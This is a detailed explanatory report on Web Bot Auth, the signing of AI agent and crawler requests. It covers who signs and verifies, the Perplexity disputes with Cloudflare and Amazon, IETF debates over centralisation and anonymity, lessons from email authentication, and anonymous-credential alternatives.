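| Amazon's AgentCore Browser | Those from browsers whose owner has switched signing on | Amazon's documentation |
| Browserbase | Those of customers admitted to a beta | Browserbase's documentation |
| Anchor Browser | Outbound traffic | Anchor's documentation |
| Cloudflare's Browser Rendering and URL Scanner | Outbound requests | Cloudflare's announcements |
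| Meta's Muse and Meta-WebIndexer | A small number | DataDome's observations |

OpenAI signs its browsing agent's traffic with keys hosted at chatgpt.com, according to its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. OpenAI instead asks sites to admit its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, by allowing its name in robots.txt and accepting traffic from its published IP ranges.

Google's commitment is narrower than its place in the table suggests. *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* describes a test with only some of the AI agents that run on Google's servers, and those agents don't sign every request. Google says it is going slowly because the draft may still change and because websites have decades of systems and policies built around IP addresses and User-Agent names. It therefore tells sites to keep using IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent text, and to fall back on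 the IP address when a request has no signature.

Google's signing guidance covers only Google-Agent, which Google added to its crawler documentation on 20 March 2026, about six weeks before it published the guidance. Sites still have to verify Googlebot without signatures.

Google and OpenAI also use different versions of the header. Google sends the labelled form, `g="https://agent.bot.goog"`. According to Cloudflare's August documentation, its servers reject that form, so a signed request from Google-Agent would fail there unless Cloudflare has made an exception. Cloudflare could still recognise the agent by its IP address. OpenAI sends the older form, which Cloudflare accepts but a verifier built to the September draft may reject.

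Amazon's browser handles most of the signing work for the customer. AWS introduced signing as a preview in nine regions in October 2025 and promised to generate the keys, sign the requests and register the identity with Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN Security, three companies that filter bots. Browserbase's signing was still in beta in May 2026, and customers had to ask for access.

The evidence on Meta comes from Jérôme Segura, who heads threat research at DataDome. Rijo reports that Segura saw signatures from at least two Meta agents, Muse and the search crawler Meta-WebIndexer, and that the first signatures may have come under a third name, Meta-ExternalTest. At the end of October, Meta's public crawler page mentioned neither that name nor signatures, and described only checks by IP address. Segura called the signing a silent test, but he inferred this from traffic.

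It is less clear whether Anthropic, Microsoft or Perplexity sign. Rijo's September account of who signs includes none of them, but this is weak evidence that they don't, since Meta's signatures appeared without an announcement and one of the three could be running a similar test. The Anthropic fetcher that Chen and colleagues studied proved its identity by its published address.

Most agents in the table are remote browsers that work for users, with Meta-WebIndexer the main exception. This pattern makes sense because a remote browser usually shares its addresses with many strangers and has few other ways to show who runs it. By contrast, sites already trust Googlebot's addresses, so a signature would add little to its access.

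### Who checks

Cloudflare, Amazon's firewall, Akamai, HUMAN, DataDome and the hosting company Vercel all check signatures. Most site owners therefore get the check automatically, but they often have to allow the agent in themselves. OpenAI's instructions for allowing its browser differ by provider and use three names for it. On Vercel the owner does nothing. On Akamai the owner creates a custom bot category, adds a bot called "ChatGPT Agent" to it, and sets the category to "Allow" in a separate security policy. On Cloudflare the owner can change the setting for "dots, OpenAI" or write a rule for "ChatGPT Operator".

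Akamai classifies any request with a valid signature as a validated bot and lets the customer allow, challenge, delay or block it. Amazon's firewall lets signed agents through by default. Until November 2025, according to AWS, the firewall's rule for AI bots blocked any that Amazon couldn't verify.

A site can also check signatures itself. SeatGeek, a ticket marketplace, added a check for ChatGPT's signatures to Kong, software that handles requests before they reach its servers. Its engineers describe several details that are easy to get wrong. The signed path must leave out the query string. The key address arrives already in quotation marks, so the program mustn't add more. The components must go into the signature base in the order given by `Signature-Input`, so the program can't assume a fixed order. To find such errors, the engineers ran real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's open-source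 library and compared its output with their own. Any one of these mistakes makes genuine requests fail the check, so a small site has good reason to leave the job to its CDN.

For sites where checking a signature before answering would take too long, Google suggests answering at once, checking the signature afterwards, and penalising the sender's later requests if the check fails. This is reasonable for showing a product page but would be a poor way to handle an order.

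### How much traffic carries a signature?

The announcements show that several large companies can sign and check requests, but not how common the practice is. Google doesn't state what share of Google-Agent's requests it signs. Segura wrote of "a relatively small number" from Meta but gave no count or percentage.

One published log gives some actual counts. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, searched it for requests with a `Signature-Input` header while testing Amazon's new firewall feature in late 2025:

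| Sender, as far as Classmethod could tell | Requests |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 1,360 |
| Manus, an AI agent (two names) | 68 |
| An unnamed Chrome browser on Linux | 43 |
| Amazon's AgentCore Browser | 42 |
| Proximic, a crawler | 3 |

Cloudflare's own traffic made up 90% of the 1,516 requests, and Amazon's firewall labelled it `unknown_bot`, which means the firewall didn't have the key. So most of the signatures in this log didn't help the sender. The search also matched any request with the header, even if the signature was invalid or unrelated to Web Bot Auth. The counts come from a single log from over a year ago, and without a total for all bot requests, they can't be converted into a share of bot traffic.

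A proper estimate of the signed share would need counts from many unrelated sites. A CDN could produce such an estimate fairly easily. Cloudflare already shows the traffic pattern of each agent in its public directory, and it recognises some of those agents only by their signatures.

Anybody could estimate the number of live key directories by requesting the reserved path from a long list of domains. The estimate would include abandoned experiments and miss keys published at other addresses, and it could count one hosting service thousands of times if each customer had a subdomain.

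The share of sites that verify signatures is the hardest to measure from outside. A tester could send each site the same request twice from one IP address, once with a valid signature and once with a broken one, and compare the replies. But a site that checks signatures only for its statistics would reply the same way to both, and so would a site that doesn't recognise the tester's key. The nearest available number comes from a single verifier, Cloudflare, which claims to serve more than 20% of web domains. That number doesn't show how many of those sites' owners treat a signed agent any differently.

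### What signing gets an operator

The usual promise of signing is fewer interruptions. In slides for the IETF meeting of July 2025, Google's reCAPTCHA team described agents as "guilty by association", because anti-abuse systems have long treated automation as a sign of abuse. The team thought everyone's incentives were aligned, since users want to automate their tasks, agents try to complete them, and sites want users, including those who send agents. On this view, anti-abuse systems are just an obstacle, and they can let an agent through if it signs its requests.

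That fits a shoe shop quite well, but not a publisher that earns its money from people viewing ads or a bank that worries about stolen accounts.

Even at a willing site, a signature helps only if somebody checks it. Browserbase compares its signature to a passport and concedes that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. Operators and sites each have reason to wait for the other, since an operator gains nothing from signing if sites don't check, and a site gains little from checking while few agents sign. CDNs partly solve this, because an operator that registers with one reaches all its customers at once. This probably explains why adoption has followed CDNs and bot-protection companies rather than individual sites like SeatGeek.

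Amazon's offer of fewer CAPTCHAs is similarly limited, because *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* promises less friction only on domains that allow verified bots. Some sites admit only specific bots, and they couldn't admit individual AgentCore customers separately while those customers shared Amazon's key. In October 2025, Amazon planned to give customers their own keys once the protocol was final, and the IETF working group expected to finish its specifications by the following April. The working group's delay may therefore be holding up one of the benefits of signing.

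### Paying to get in

Cloudflare opened a private beta of pay per crawl on 1 July 2025, the same day it added signatures to its verified-bots program. A site that charges for access can answer a crawler's request with status 402, "Payment Required", and withhold the page until the crawler agrees to pay.

Rijo points out that charging a crawler requires knowing which crawler it is. If the User-Agent header were accepted as proof of identity, the copier from the earlier examples could crawl as Googlebot, and Google would be billed for it.

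Payment also makes replaying a captured signature more serious. Suppose a crawler's signature lasts an hour and covers only the shop's name and the crawler's key address. Someone who captured it could fetch two pages a second until it expired, and at one cent a page the operator would owe $72 for 7,200 pages it never received. A paying crawler should sign the full address of each page and the price it accepts, so that a copied signature can't be used to buy anything else.

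For an operator, paid access is a better reason to sign than a vague promise of trust, because it may open pages that would otherwise stay closed. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, describes an announcement of 4 August that extended paid access from crawlers to any caller and any kind of resource, but identity is optional in that scheme. If an agent can pay directly, the site has less need to know who sent it, and the operator has one fewer reason to sign.

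### What signing costs an operator

A signed agent is easy to refuse because the site can tell exactly which requests to block. Owen (2026), in *What websites blocking AI agents means for your work*, relays reporting by The Verge that several well-known sites were turning agents away by October 2026. Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licence. Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts, citing security. A valid signature doesn't resolve any of these objections.

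Some sites object to an agent by name before verification comes up. Known Agents' *What is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser?* reports that 7% of top websites disallow Amazon's browser in robots.txt. Known Agents, which sells bot blocking, adds that the browser isn't expected to obey the file.

When Amazon wanted to keep Meta's Muse out of its shop in September 2026, Muse had no User-Agent name to put in robots.txt, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Segura dates Meta's first signatures to about 12 October, roughly two weeks after Manic's article. Meta may have decided that being unidentifiable had stopped working, but the timing could be a coincidence.

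Amazon sells a browser that signs its requests to get past other companies' defences, but it blocks Muse from its own shop and has sued Perplexity.

Chen and colleagues' refusal rates allow a rough estimate of how much access AI agents lose by identifying themselves honestly. If every agent that proved its identity recovered 77% of the refused pages, as Anthropic's fetcher did, about 4–6% of sites would still refuse it, compared with 0.5% for Firefox.

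So an operator that now uses an AI name without proof should gain a lot by adding proof, while one that poses as Firefox would probably lose some access. The gap is probably smaller than the figures indicate, because sites may also detect a real agent in disguise by its behaviour or its browser's fingerprint. It is still wide enough to explain why an operator used to passing as a person might not want to sign.

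### Perplexity and the undeclared crawlers

Cloudflare accused Perplexity of that kind of disguise in August 2025 and removed the company from its verified list. Cloudflare had set up new domains that no search engine had indexed, with robots.txt files that barred all bots. It then asked Perplexity's search engine about them and got detailed answers. According to Cloudflare, when sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests followed from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser, using addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges.

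Perplexity replied that an assistant that opens a page to answer a question a user has just asked isn't a crawler, so rules for crawlers shouldn't apply to it. It also said that it occasionally used Browserbase's remote browsers, and that Cloudflare had mistaken other Browserbase traffic for Perplexity's.

Signatures could help with the second reply. If Browserbase had signed each request and recorded which customer it came from, the two companies could have compared logs. Signatures from Perplexity alone would not have settled the question, because the disputed requests would still have been unsigned.

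The first reply concerns what users are entitled to do through a machine, which a signature cannot settle. Amazon sued over a version of this question.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Comet is a web browser from Perplexity with a built-in AI assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that it had used Comet to covertly get into customers' private accounts and place orders for them. In March 2026 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's shop.

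The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted the injunction on 4 August. It found Amazon unlikely to succeed in its claim that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer-hacking law, Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports.

The reasoning depends on how Comet works. 杨 (2026), in *美国法院撤销智能体访问禁令 或为代理式AI创新松绑*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, sets it out:

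1. The assistant runs in the browser on the user's own computer.
2. It takes a picture of the screen and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's instructions.
3. The servers send back directions on what to do next.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out on Amazon's site.

The court held that the user, not Perplexity, had visited Amazon's shop, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. According to 杨, no federal appeals court had ruled before on whether an AI tool acting for a user may lawfully access a platform. The court also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

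Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity had said in August that it would keep fighting for people's right to choose any AI they like.

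Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar this kind of traffic. That goes further than the ruling, which addressed only whether to keep a temporary order, under one kind of law, against a browser that runs on the user's computer. Muse, ChatGPT's Cloud browser and AgentCore all browse from cloud servers. When one of them opens a page on Amazon, a machine chosen by the operator contacts Amazon's server, so the argument that worked for Perplexity doesn't obviously apply. Manic assumes Amazon can no longer use hacking law against Muse, but a court could still rule otherwise.

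The ruling gives an operator some reason to run its agent on the user's computer, where it may have better legal protection. But signing works badly there, so sites may be unable to identify the agent. Perplexity couldn't safely put one private key in every copy of Comet, because any user could extract it and sign as Perplexity. A separate key for each copy would give every user an identifier that sites could track. Perplexity could keep the key on its servers and sign each request there, but that would add an exchange with Perplexity to every page load. Cloud agents can sign easily because the operator controls the machines.

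### Does any law require it?

Probably no law in force requires an agent to tell a website who operates it. 杨 found in August 2026 that the world lacked specific rules on access by AI agents, so it was unclear which platforms may block agents, on what grounds, or under whose supervision. Fang Yu of the Internet Society of China told 杨 that governments should start with guidance, model cases and industry self-regulation, and write binding rules only after the industry broadly agrees on their content.

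The nearest laws protect people who are talking to a machine and do not cover an agent that fetches a page from a web server. California forbids using a bot to deceive a person about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Both laws require only that the person know they are dealing with a machine.

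Meunier and Major list compliance with transparency rules first among the reasons for agents to identify themselves, but they don't name a rule. Legal compliance is not among the three reasons for authentication in the working group's charter.

For now, the duty to identify an agent comes from contracts and programs like Cloudflare's, which an operator can decline to join. A site can put a similar duty in its terms of use, but terms bind only those who have accepted them. Amazon's customers accept its conditions when they open an account. It is less clear whether a company whose agent shops through a customer's account has accepted them too, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling on hacking law doesn't settle this.

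## Does signing harm anonymous and small automated clients?

Some of the strongest objections to Web Bot Auth came from inside the IETF. When the working group met in Montréal on 4 November 2025, twelve days after the IETF chartered it, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked it to define the problem before discussing any protocol. Kevin O'Connor expected the effect on the web as a whole to be negative. According to the IETF minutes, David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded by the end that they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

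Rescorla argued that the internet is for its users, that what happens to bots doesn't matter in itself, and that the priority should be protecting anonymous browsing. Rescorla wanted the group to work on shielding sites from heavy traffic instead of helping them tell bots apart.

### The price a stranger sees

Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for shoppers, which might send a bot to find out what price a shop shows to an anonymous person. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it a different price, which makes the check worthless. Samuel Schlesinger found this example very compelling and said that helping a site to block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome.

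Some evidence supports this worry. Nottingham mentions anecdotal evidence that some sites keep commercially sensitive information such as prices away from bots, and Chen and colleagues got an altered page from 5% of sites when they used ChatGPT-User's name. McKenna (2025), in *Mission-Critical Web Data Use Cases & Web Bot-Auth Implications*, slides for the same meeting, adds that some sites send false data as retaliation or deterrence. McKenna runs Sequentum, a web-data company, and so has a stake in keeping scraping easy.

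McKenna predicted that sites would use signatures to block their "opponents", and listed some likely pairs: Walmart and Amazon, governments and watchdogs, the social network X and a group that monitors hate speech. A shop can already try to block a rival's price checker, but it has to guess which visitor is the checker. If the checker signs its requests, the shop can block it with one rule.

The obvious answer is for Consumer Reports not to sign. Nottingham points out that a bot that looks just like an ordinary browser can probably still see what people see. McKenna (2025) likewise wrote in an email after the meeting, *Re: Thank you and follow up*, that many legitimate bots won't identify themselves. So the watchdog's problem depends on whether it can keep operating without a signature.

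### A fast lane

Gillmor's second argument applies even if no one forces bots to sign. Gillmor said that if sites keep trying to block scrapers and scrapers keep trying to evade them, with or without Web Bot Auth, its total effect would be a fast lane for well-resourced operators. Alissa Cooper agreed that commercial operators would be fine and wanted the group to think about independent, well-meaning operators with little money.

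Signing is cheap. A domain costs about $10 a year, a key pair costs nothing, and free software makes the signatures. But a small operator lacks a track record. A new search engine can sign as correctly as Google does, but site owners who have dealt with Googlebot for years have no reason to give the newcomer the same access. Nottingham raised this risk of centralisation at the meeting.

Cooper's other objection, that identity is a poor proxy for good behaviour, matters most for these newcomers. A site that relies on familiar names will rank a careful but unknown crawler below a familiar one that overloads its servers with requests. If the site measured behaviour directly, the careful crawler would rank higher from its first day.

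The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, brought the dispute to a wider audience in June 2026. EFF defends automated access because journalists, researchers and archivists depend on it. In its article, which the technology blog Techdirt republished as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF*, EFF supports protecting sites from aggressive bots but calls the cryptographic identification of bots "a much more dangerous path". Sites could restrict crawling to a list of approved signers and charge for a place on it, which would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups that can't pay.

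### What the supporters answer

Thibault Meunier, who co-writes the protocol, admitted in Montréal that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said it was also meant to give bots fair access to the internet. Michael Richardson wrote on the mailing list that week that the group wants to approve well-behaved bots so they can avoid the heavy defences. Sites will need those defences anyway, because badly behaved bots won't go away.

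Supporters can also point to problems with how sites block bots now. Nottingham describes the usual method, blocking an IP address, as crude. It also blocks everyone else who uses the address, then or later, and the blocked client doesn't learn why or what to do about it. A bot on a rented server also loses its reputation whenever its address changes. An operator that owns its addresses doesn't have this problem, so the present system already favours large operators.

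In an email titled *Re: Web Bot Auth - Use Cases*, Lindahl (2025) of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a free archive of web pages, argued that lists of IP addresses are easy to get for many of the larger good bots, and attached data on 16 of them. The lists come from nine operators, including Google, Microsoft's Bing, OpenAI and Apple. Common Crawl is the only non-profit among them. Lindahl meant that such lists are useful even if they are incomplete, which is true, but they are most useful to operators that big sites already know. A small archive with a domain and a rented server could publish a signing key far more easily than it could get a stable block of addresses.

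McKenna's alternative doesn't require bots to identify themselves. A site would publish a yes-or-no answer to the question "Are you healthy?", and every bot would slow down or stop when the answer was no. Richardson objected that only well-behaved bots would check. McKenna replied that the bots that kept going would then be much easier to spot. That seems right, and the signal would be easy to add, but it only deals with overload and doesn't help a site that objects to a visitor's purpose.

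Some Techdirt readers sided with the sites. One, who had run websites for decades, reported spending thousands of hours on defences against AI scrapers. Techdirt's operator replied that the blog doesn't try to block them and has had little trouble. These are anecdotes, and the difference may be due to the kind of site, since another reader noted that Techdirt serves small pages of plain text. Even so, a reader fairly complained that EFF offers overloaded sites no alternative.

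Another reader suggested that the law should let a bot ignore robots.txt if it served a legitimate interest, provided the bot linked to a page that named its operator, stated its legal basis and gave a contact. Small public-interest bots would then gain something by identifying themselves, which Web Bot Auth doesn't guarantee. The proposal wouldn't help the price checker, because it fails as soon as the shop recognises it.

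### From Montréal to a working-group draft

The concern about centralisation predates the working group. According to *webbotauth* (2025), a summary of the exploratory session in July 2025, participants worried that operators and sites would gradually move to the few services able to do the checking.

After Montréal, Nottingham sorted the group's possible goals by how much people disagreed about them:

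| Goal | How contested | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limit bots that overload a site | Little | Everyone benefits from a working site |
| Audit what bots do | Little | Most people accept that bots should answer for their behaviour |
| Separate bots from people in statistics | Little, if it involves no tracking | Sites need to understand their traffic |
| Authenticate a site's own services, such as uptime monitors | Little | The open question is whether the charter covers it |
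| Decide which bots get in | Disputed | All bots might end up having to authenticate |
| Show bots different content | Probably disputed, if the bot hasn't agreed | Powerful sites could mislead without anyone noticing |

Nottingham reports the argument that bots keep powerful sites in check, but adds that some bots have a lot of power over sites, so helping sites doesn't always help the stronger party.

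The agenda in the chairs' slides (IETF, 2026) for an interim meeting in 2026 allotted Nottingham 30 minutes for the use cases and McKenna 20 for those of "responsible" data collectors. A Techdirt reader who looked up the minutes of the meeting on 13 April reported a vote of 7 to 2 on tackling bots that overload sites. If that is accurate, even the least contested goal had some opposition, though nine people are a small sample of any working group.

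By July the critics had their own proposal, an anonymous alternative by Rescorla and Richard Barnes. The IETF agenda for 22 July allotted it as much time as Meunier and Major's signing protocol, which the group adopted on 1 September. Nottingham's use cases, which might have settled what the protocol was for, were still an individual draft when they expired a month later.

The group's IETF charter commits it to considering the objections. The group must avoid "architectural bottlenecks", and its document on operations must cover the protocol's effects on the openness of the web. Work on the protocol is moving ahead, but the group has not adopted a draft of that document.

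### How long does signing stay optional?

Meunier and Major write that clients can choose whether to sign and sites can choose how to treat signed and unsigned requests. They put the reasons for either choice outside the protocol's scope. But in their introduction, they propose that "every request from bots be signed". Nottingham's slides from July 2025 set out the same goal. Under the heading "A Better Web", they list bots with a cryptographic identity, bots with another kind of identity, and humans, but not bots without an identity.

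Even if each site decides freely and sensibly whether to admit unsigned bots, operators can end up with very little choice about signing. For example, 1,000 unsigned bots might visit a shop's site, 600 of them harmless and 400 harmful. The shop allows unsigned bots as long as fewer than half are harmful, so at 40% it lets them in. Then 300 of the harmless bots begin to sign. Now 400 of the remaining 700 unsigned bots are harmful, or 57%, so the shop starts blocking unsigned bots. The operators of another 200 harmless bots sign to get back in, which raises the harmful share to 80%. The last 100 harmless bots remain blocked, although their behavior hasn't changed. They include bots run by hobbyists who have never heard of the standard and by watchdogs that can't sign without undermining their work.

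These numbers are invented, and the result depends on harmful bots not signing. Some would sign, because a domain costs $10, and each one that did would make unsigned traffic look relatively better. But the direction of the effect seems right. Today a site can infer almost nothing from a missing signature, because hardly anyone signs. It will be able to infer more as honest operators adopt the standard, even if signing never becomes compulsory.

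People's browsers don't sign their requests, and Nottingham's slides list as a constraint that browsers must keep working without changes. A shop therefore can't refuse all unsigned visitors, only those it takes for bots. An unsigned bot that passes for Chrome keeps its access, while one that gives its own name without proof gets blocked. This gives bots a reason to disguise themselves, a bad incentive that Chen and colleagues also found in today's refusals.

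Signing also leaves some people worse off. According to Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era*, people whose browsers hide their IP addresses and fingerprints already get more CAPTCHAs, login demands and block pages. If sites get stricter with unsigned traffic that looks automated, they will be stricter with these people as well.

So far, sites have moved towards requiring some proof of identity, and a signature is only one of the kinds they accept. Cloudflare blocks bots that it recognises but hasn't verified, but operators can also qualify with an address list or reverse DNS. Signing gives small operators that can't manage either another way to qualify. Anonymous and small clients could be harmed later if large sites stop accepting the other proofs, or if reading a public page comes to require verification of any kind. Nottingham's open questions include what could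 reduce the harm if authentication becomes the default and whether a standard would help or get in the way, and the group hasn't answered them.

### Email went through this first

At the Montréal meeting, John Levine said the discussion felt very similar to email and its spam problems. He said email reputation was imperfect even after three decades of development, and told the group to also look at the bad ideas people had considered along the way.

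Email senders could originally write any name in the "From" line, just as web clients can still write any name in the User-Agent header, so receivers resorted to blocking IP addresses. Two later methods tied messages to domains. With SPF, a domain's owner lists the IP addresses allowed to send its mail. The IETF published the other method, DKIM, in 2007 after merging designs from Yahoo and Cisco. With DKIM, the sending server signs parts of the message and a hash of its text, and the receiver gets the public key from the domain's DNS records. Web Bot Auth does nearly the same for web requests.

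DKIM works well against forgery of a particular domain once the owner also uses DMARC to ask receivers to reject mail that fails the checks. A bank, for example, can make it very hard for anyone else to send mail from its exact address. DKIM also gave spam filters a more dependable domain name to attach a reputation to, but it did not stop spam, because spammers can register domains and sign their mail correctly.

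A signature by itself has little effect on spam filtering on the working group's own mailing list. The IETF's mail filter adds up points for each message and treats 5 or more as spam. McKenna's email scored −2.099. It got 0.1 for having a DKIM signature and −0.1 for each of three checks the signature passed, a total of −0.2. The filter's statistical analysis of the text contributed −1.9, more than nine times as much. Lindahl's email got 0.1 for having a signature and −0.1 because the signature was valid, so the signature had no net effect. It missed the credit for matching the author's domain because it was made under a domain belonging to Google's mail service, not commoncrawl.org.

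Both messages came through Google's mail servers. Two emails can't show a trend, but it is well known that many small organisations have stopped running their own mail servers because large providers kept rejecting their mail or filing it as spam, even with SPF and DKIM set up correctly. A server that sends ten messages a day gives Gmail very little evidence of good conduct, and abuse from other servers in the same block of addresses can count against it. Sending the mail through Google or Microsoft solves the problem but concentrates more email with those companies.

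DKIM also started out as optional. The standard advised receivers not to reject a message only because it had no signature. Seventeen years later, in February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring SPF or DKIM from everyone who sends mail to their users. Bulk senders (for Gmail, those sending about 5,000 messages a day or more) need SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These two very large receivers imposed the requirements without a decision by a standards body, once most legitimate mail already passed the checks.

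Reputation probably hurt small email senders more than the formal rule did. The rule asks more of large senders, and setting up SPF takes an afternoon. Reputation was never written into a standard, and a newcomer can't fix it by configuring a server. This suggests that a mandatory signature for bots would be a nuisance, and that small operators would be harmed mainly by how sites judge them after a signature passes.

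Bot traffic differs from email in two ways. A mail provider has a reason to accept mail from unknown senders, because its own users complain when they miss a message, but nobody at the shop complains when a price checker gets blocked. On the other hand, a bot can pose as a browser, while a mail server can't pose as anything else.

### Proving membership without giving a name

Rescorla and Barnes published the second version of *Anonymous Bot Authentication* on 19 July 2026. They want sites to be able to control bots without being able to pick out the ones acting in the public interest. Their examples are bots that track law enforcement, look for discrimination on job or housing sites, or compare prices.

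They build on anonymous credentials, which several companies are developing mainly for people. Mozilla reasons that bots do harm because they operate at scale, so a site only needs to know whether a visitor is within a reasonable limit. A VPN company could vouch for each of its subscribers, and sites could limit each subscriber without learning who they were. Cloudflare is working with Mozilla on this, and its *Anonymous credentials* (2025) had already argued for limiting AI agents the same way. The supporters and critics of signing overlap here. Rescorla and Barnes use the architecture from *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026), by Schlesinger, Dennis Jackson of Mozilla, and Meunier.

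Suppose that a small price-comparison site wants its bot to read the shop's catalogue. The scheme works like this:

1. **The bot registers with an anchor.** An anchor is an organisation that vets bots under a published policy. It might check that the operator is a registered company or holds a domain, or just charge $100.
2. **The anchor issues an endorsement.** This is a small signed file, which the bot can use at any number of sites.
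3. **The bot proves to the shop that it has an endorsement.** It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the shop that a statement is true and gives away nothing else. The shop learns that this anchor has endorsed the bot, and that the bot hasn't used the same endorsement there in the current period, say this week.
4. **The shop issues a credential with a usage limit.** The limit might be 5,000 pages. It has to be the same for every bot from that anchor, because the shop can't tell them apart.
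5. **The bot spends the credential as it reads.** The shop can check each time that the bot is still within its limit, but can't connect one request with another.

Step 3 has to stop a bot from collecting a new credential every minute. The proof therefore comes with a number called a nullifier, which in simplified form is

nullifier = F(s, site's domain, time period)

where F is a function that nobody can practically reverse and s is a secret tied to the endorsement. If the bot comes back to the shop for a second credential in the same week, it has to present the same nullifier, and the shop refuses. At another shop the nullifier is different, so the two shops can't match their records. The following week it changes again.

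There are several ways for a site to count a visitor's requests without recognising the visitor. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential that works a fixed number of times. Roughly, each use takes up one of 5,000 numbered slots, and the client computes a tag from the slot's number and its own secret. Tags from different slots look unrelated, but using a slot twice produces the same tag again, and the site rejects the repeat. Rescorla and Barnes choose a related design for their example.

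In this scheme, the bot makes one computationally heavy proof to get the credential and then thousands of lighter ones. Sending a full zero-knowledge proof with every request would take far more computation and bandwidth.

### What the shop can still do

| What the shop wants | With a Web Bot Auth signature | With an anonymous credential |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how much one bot reads | Yes, until it changes domain | Yes, until the period ends or it registers again |
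| Admit only bots that meet a condition | Yes, with outside evidence | Yes, if an anchor checks the condition |
| Recognise bots that change IP address | Yes | Only as members of the same group |
| Block one bot | Yes | No |
| Check whether one bot obeys robots.txt | Yes | No |
| Let in its own uptime monitor | Yes | No |
| Show bots in general a different page | Yes, if they sign | Perhaps, depending on whom the anchor endorses |

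In the last row, the shop can't single out Consumer Reports, which addresses McKenna's fear about opponents. But if an anchor endorses only bots, the shop still knows that a bot is asking and can show every bot the wrong price. Consumer Reports sees an ordinary visitor's price only if the same anchor also endorses people, so that its own credential looks like a shopper's. Rescorla and Barnes note that the techniques are the same for bots and people, but they don't specify how anchors should be structured.

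Small operators also still need an anchor to accept them. An anchor that requires a registered company excludes hobbyists, and one that charges $100 costs ten times as much as a domain. Rescorla and Barnes would like a fairly small number of anchors or policies, so that bots don't have to keep registering with new ones. That makes sense for the bots, but it gives the chosen anchors some of the power that critics object to in a CDN. A CDN could even be its own anchor, in which case it could turn an operator away at registration but couldn't track the operator's bot across the web afterwards.

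According to Mozilla (2026), building a new browser would have become virtually impossible if sites had adopted lists of approved browsers under an earlier plan. Mozilla has a similar complaint about Apple's Private Access Tokens, in use since 2022, because they depend on Apple's hardware to vouch for the user. Rescorla and Barnes's design can reduce the risk of a bad choice of gatekeeper by letting a bot prove that one of several equivalent anchors endorsed it, without showing which.

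The anonymity has weak points. An anchor could secretly use a different key for each bot, or a site could vary the anchors it accepts to narrow down who is asking. An anchor with only three members provides little anonymity. The site can also see the bot's IP address and browser fingerprint, so a bot that connects from its operator's published addresses isn't anonymous whatever credential it carries. Rescorla and Barnes warn that the design has had little security analysis. They also note that MoLE's nullifier doesn't seem to include the site's identity, which might prevent a bot from using one endorsement at two sites.

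### Twenty weeks in the catalogue

The firm that keeps copying the shop's 100,000-page catalogue could also register with an anchor. At 5,000 pages a week, one $100 registration would get it the whole catalogue in 20 weeks. It could try to finish in one week by registering 20 times under different names, for $2,000. It could also team up with a company that reads a different shop, and each could use the other's unused allowance to read twice as fast. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that firms could register repeatedly or share allowances, and say that cheap registration with low standards makes multiple credentials easy to get.

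The price compares well with Web Bot Auth, where 20 new domains cost $200, but the shop can no longer block the firm alone. With signatures, it can block `fresh1.example` after the first 5,000 pages, and the firm has to start again. With anonymous credentials, the shop may see that somebody is working through the catalogue in order, but the firm still gets a new allowance every Monday. The shop can lower the limit for all the anchor's bots or stop accepting the anchor, but either choice also hurts the price-comparison site.

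A site can penalise an anonymous client to some extent. Schlesinger and colleagues want a site to be able to adjust its trust in a client based on its behaviour, for example by changing its rate limit, and a credential can carry that adjustment without a name. The firm might lose access for the rest of its week. To keep the firm out for good, the shop would have to recognise it in the next period, which the changing nullifier is designed to prevent.

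Complaining to the anchor doesn't help much either. Rescorla and Barnes make the anchor responsible for assessing bots, since sites can't build up a reputation for each one. But the anchor doesn't see what its members do at the shop, and the shop can't tell it which member made a request. If the anchor has the names of 2,000 operators whose bots it endorsed and the shop has a log of 100,000 requests, the scheme is designed so that they can't match the names to the requests even if they cooperate. A court that obtained both sets of records would therefore have 2,000 suspects. When a remote-browser company signs for its customers, by contrast, a court can follow the logs from the shop to the company to the customer.

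Better engineering could not remove this problem and still keep operators accountable, because holding them to account means somebody has to be able to connect a request with its operator. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that controls relying on knowing the abusive party are incompatible with their scheme.

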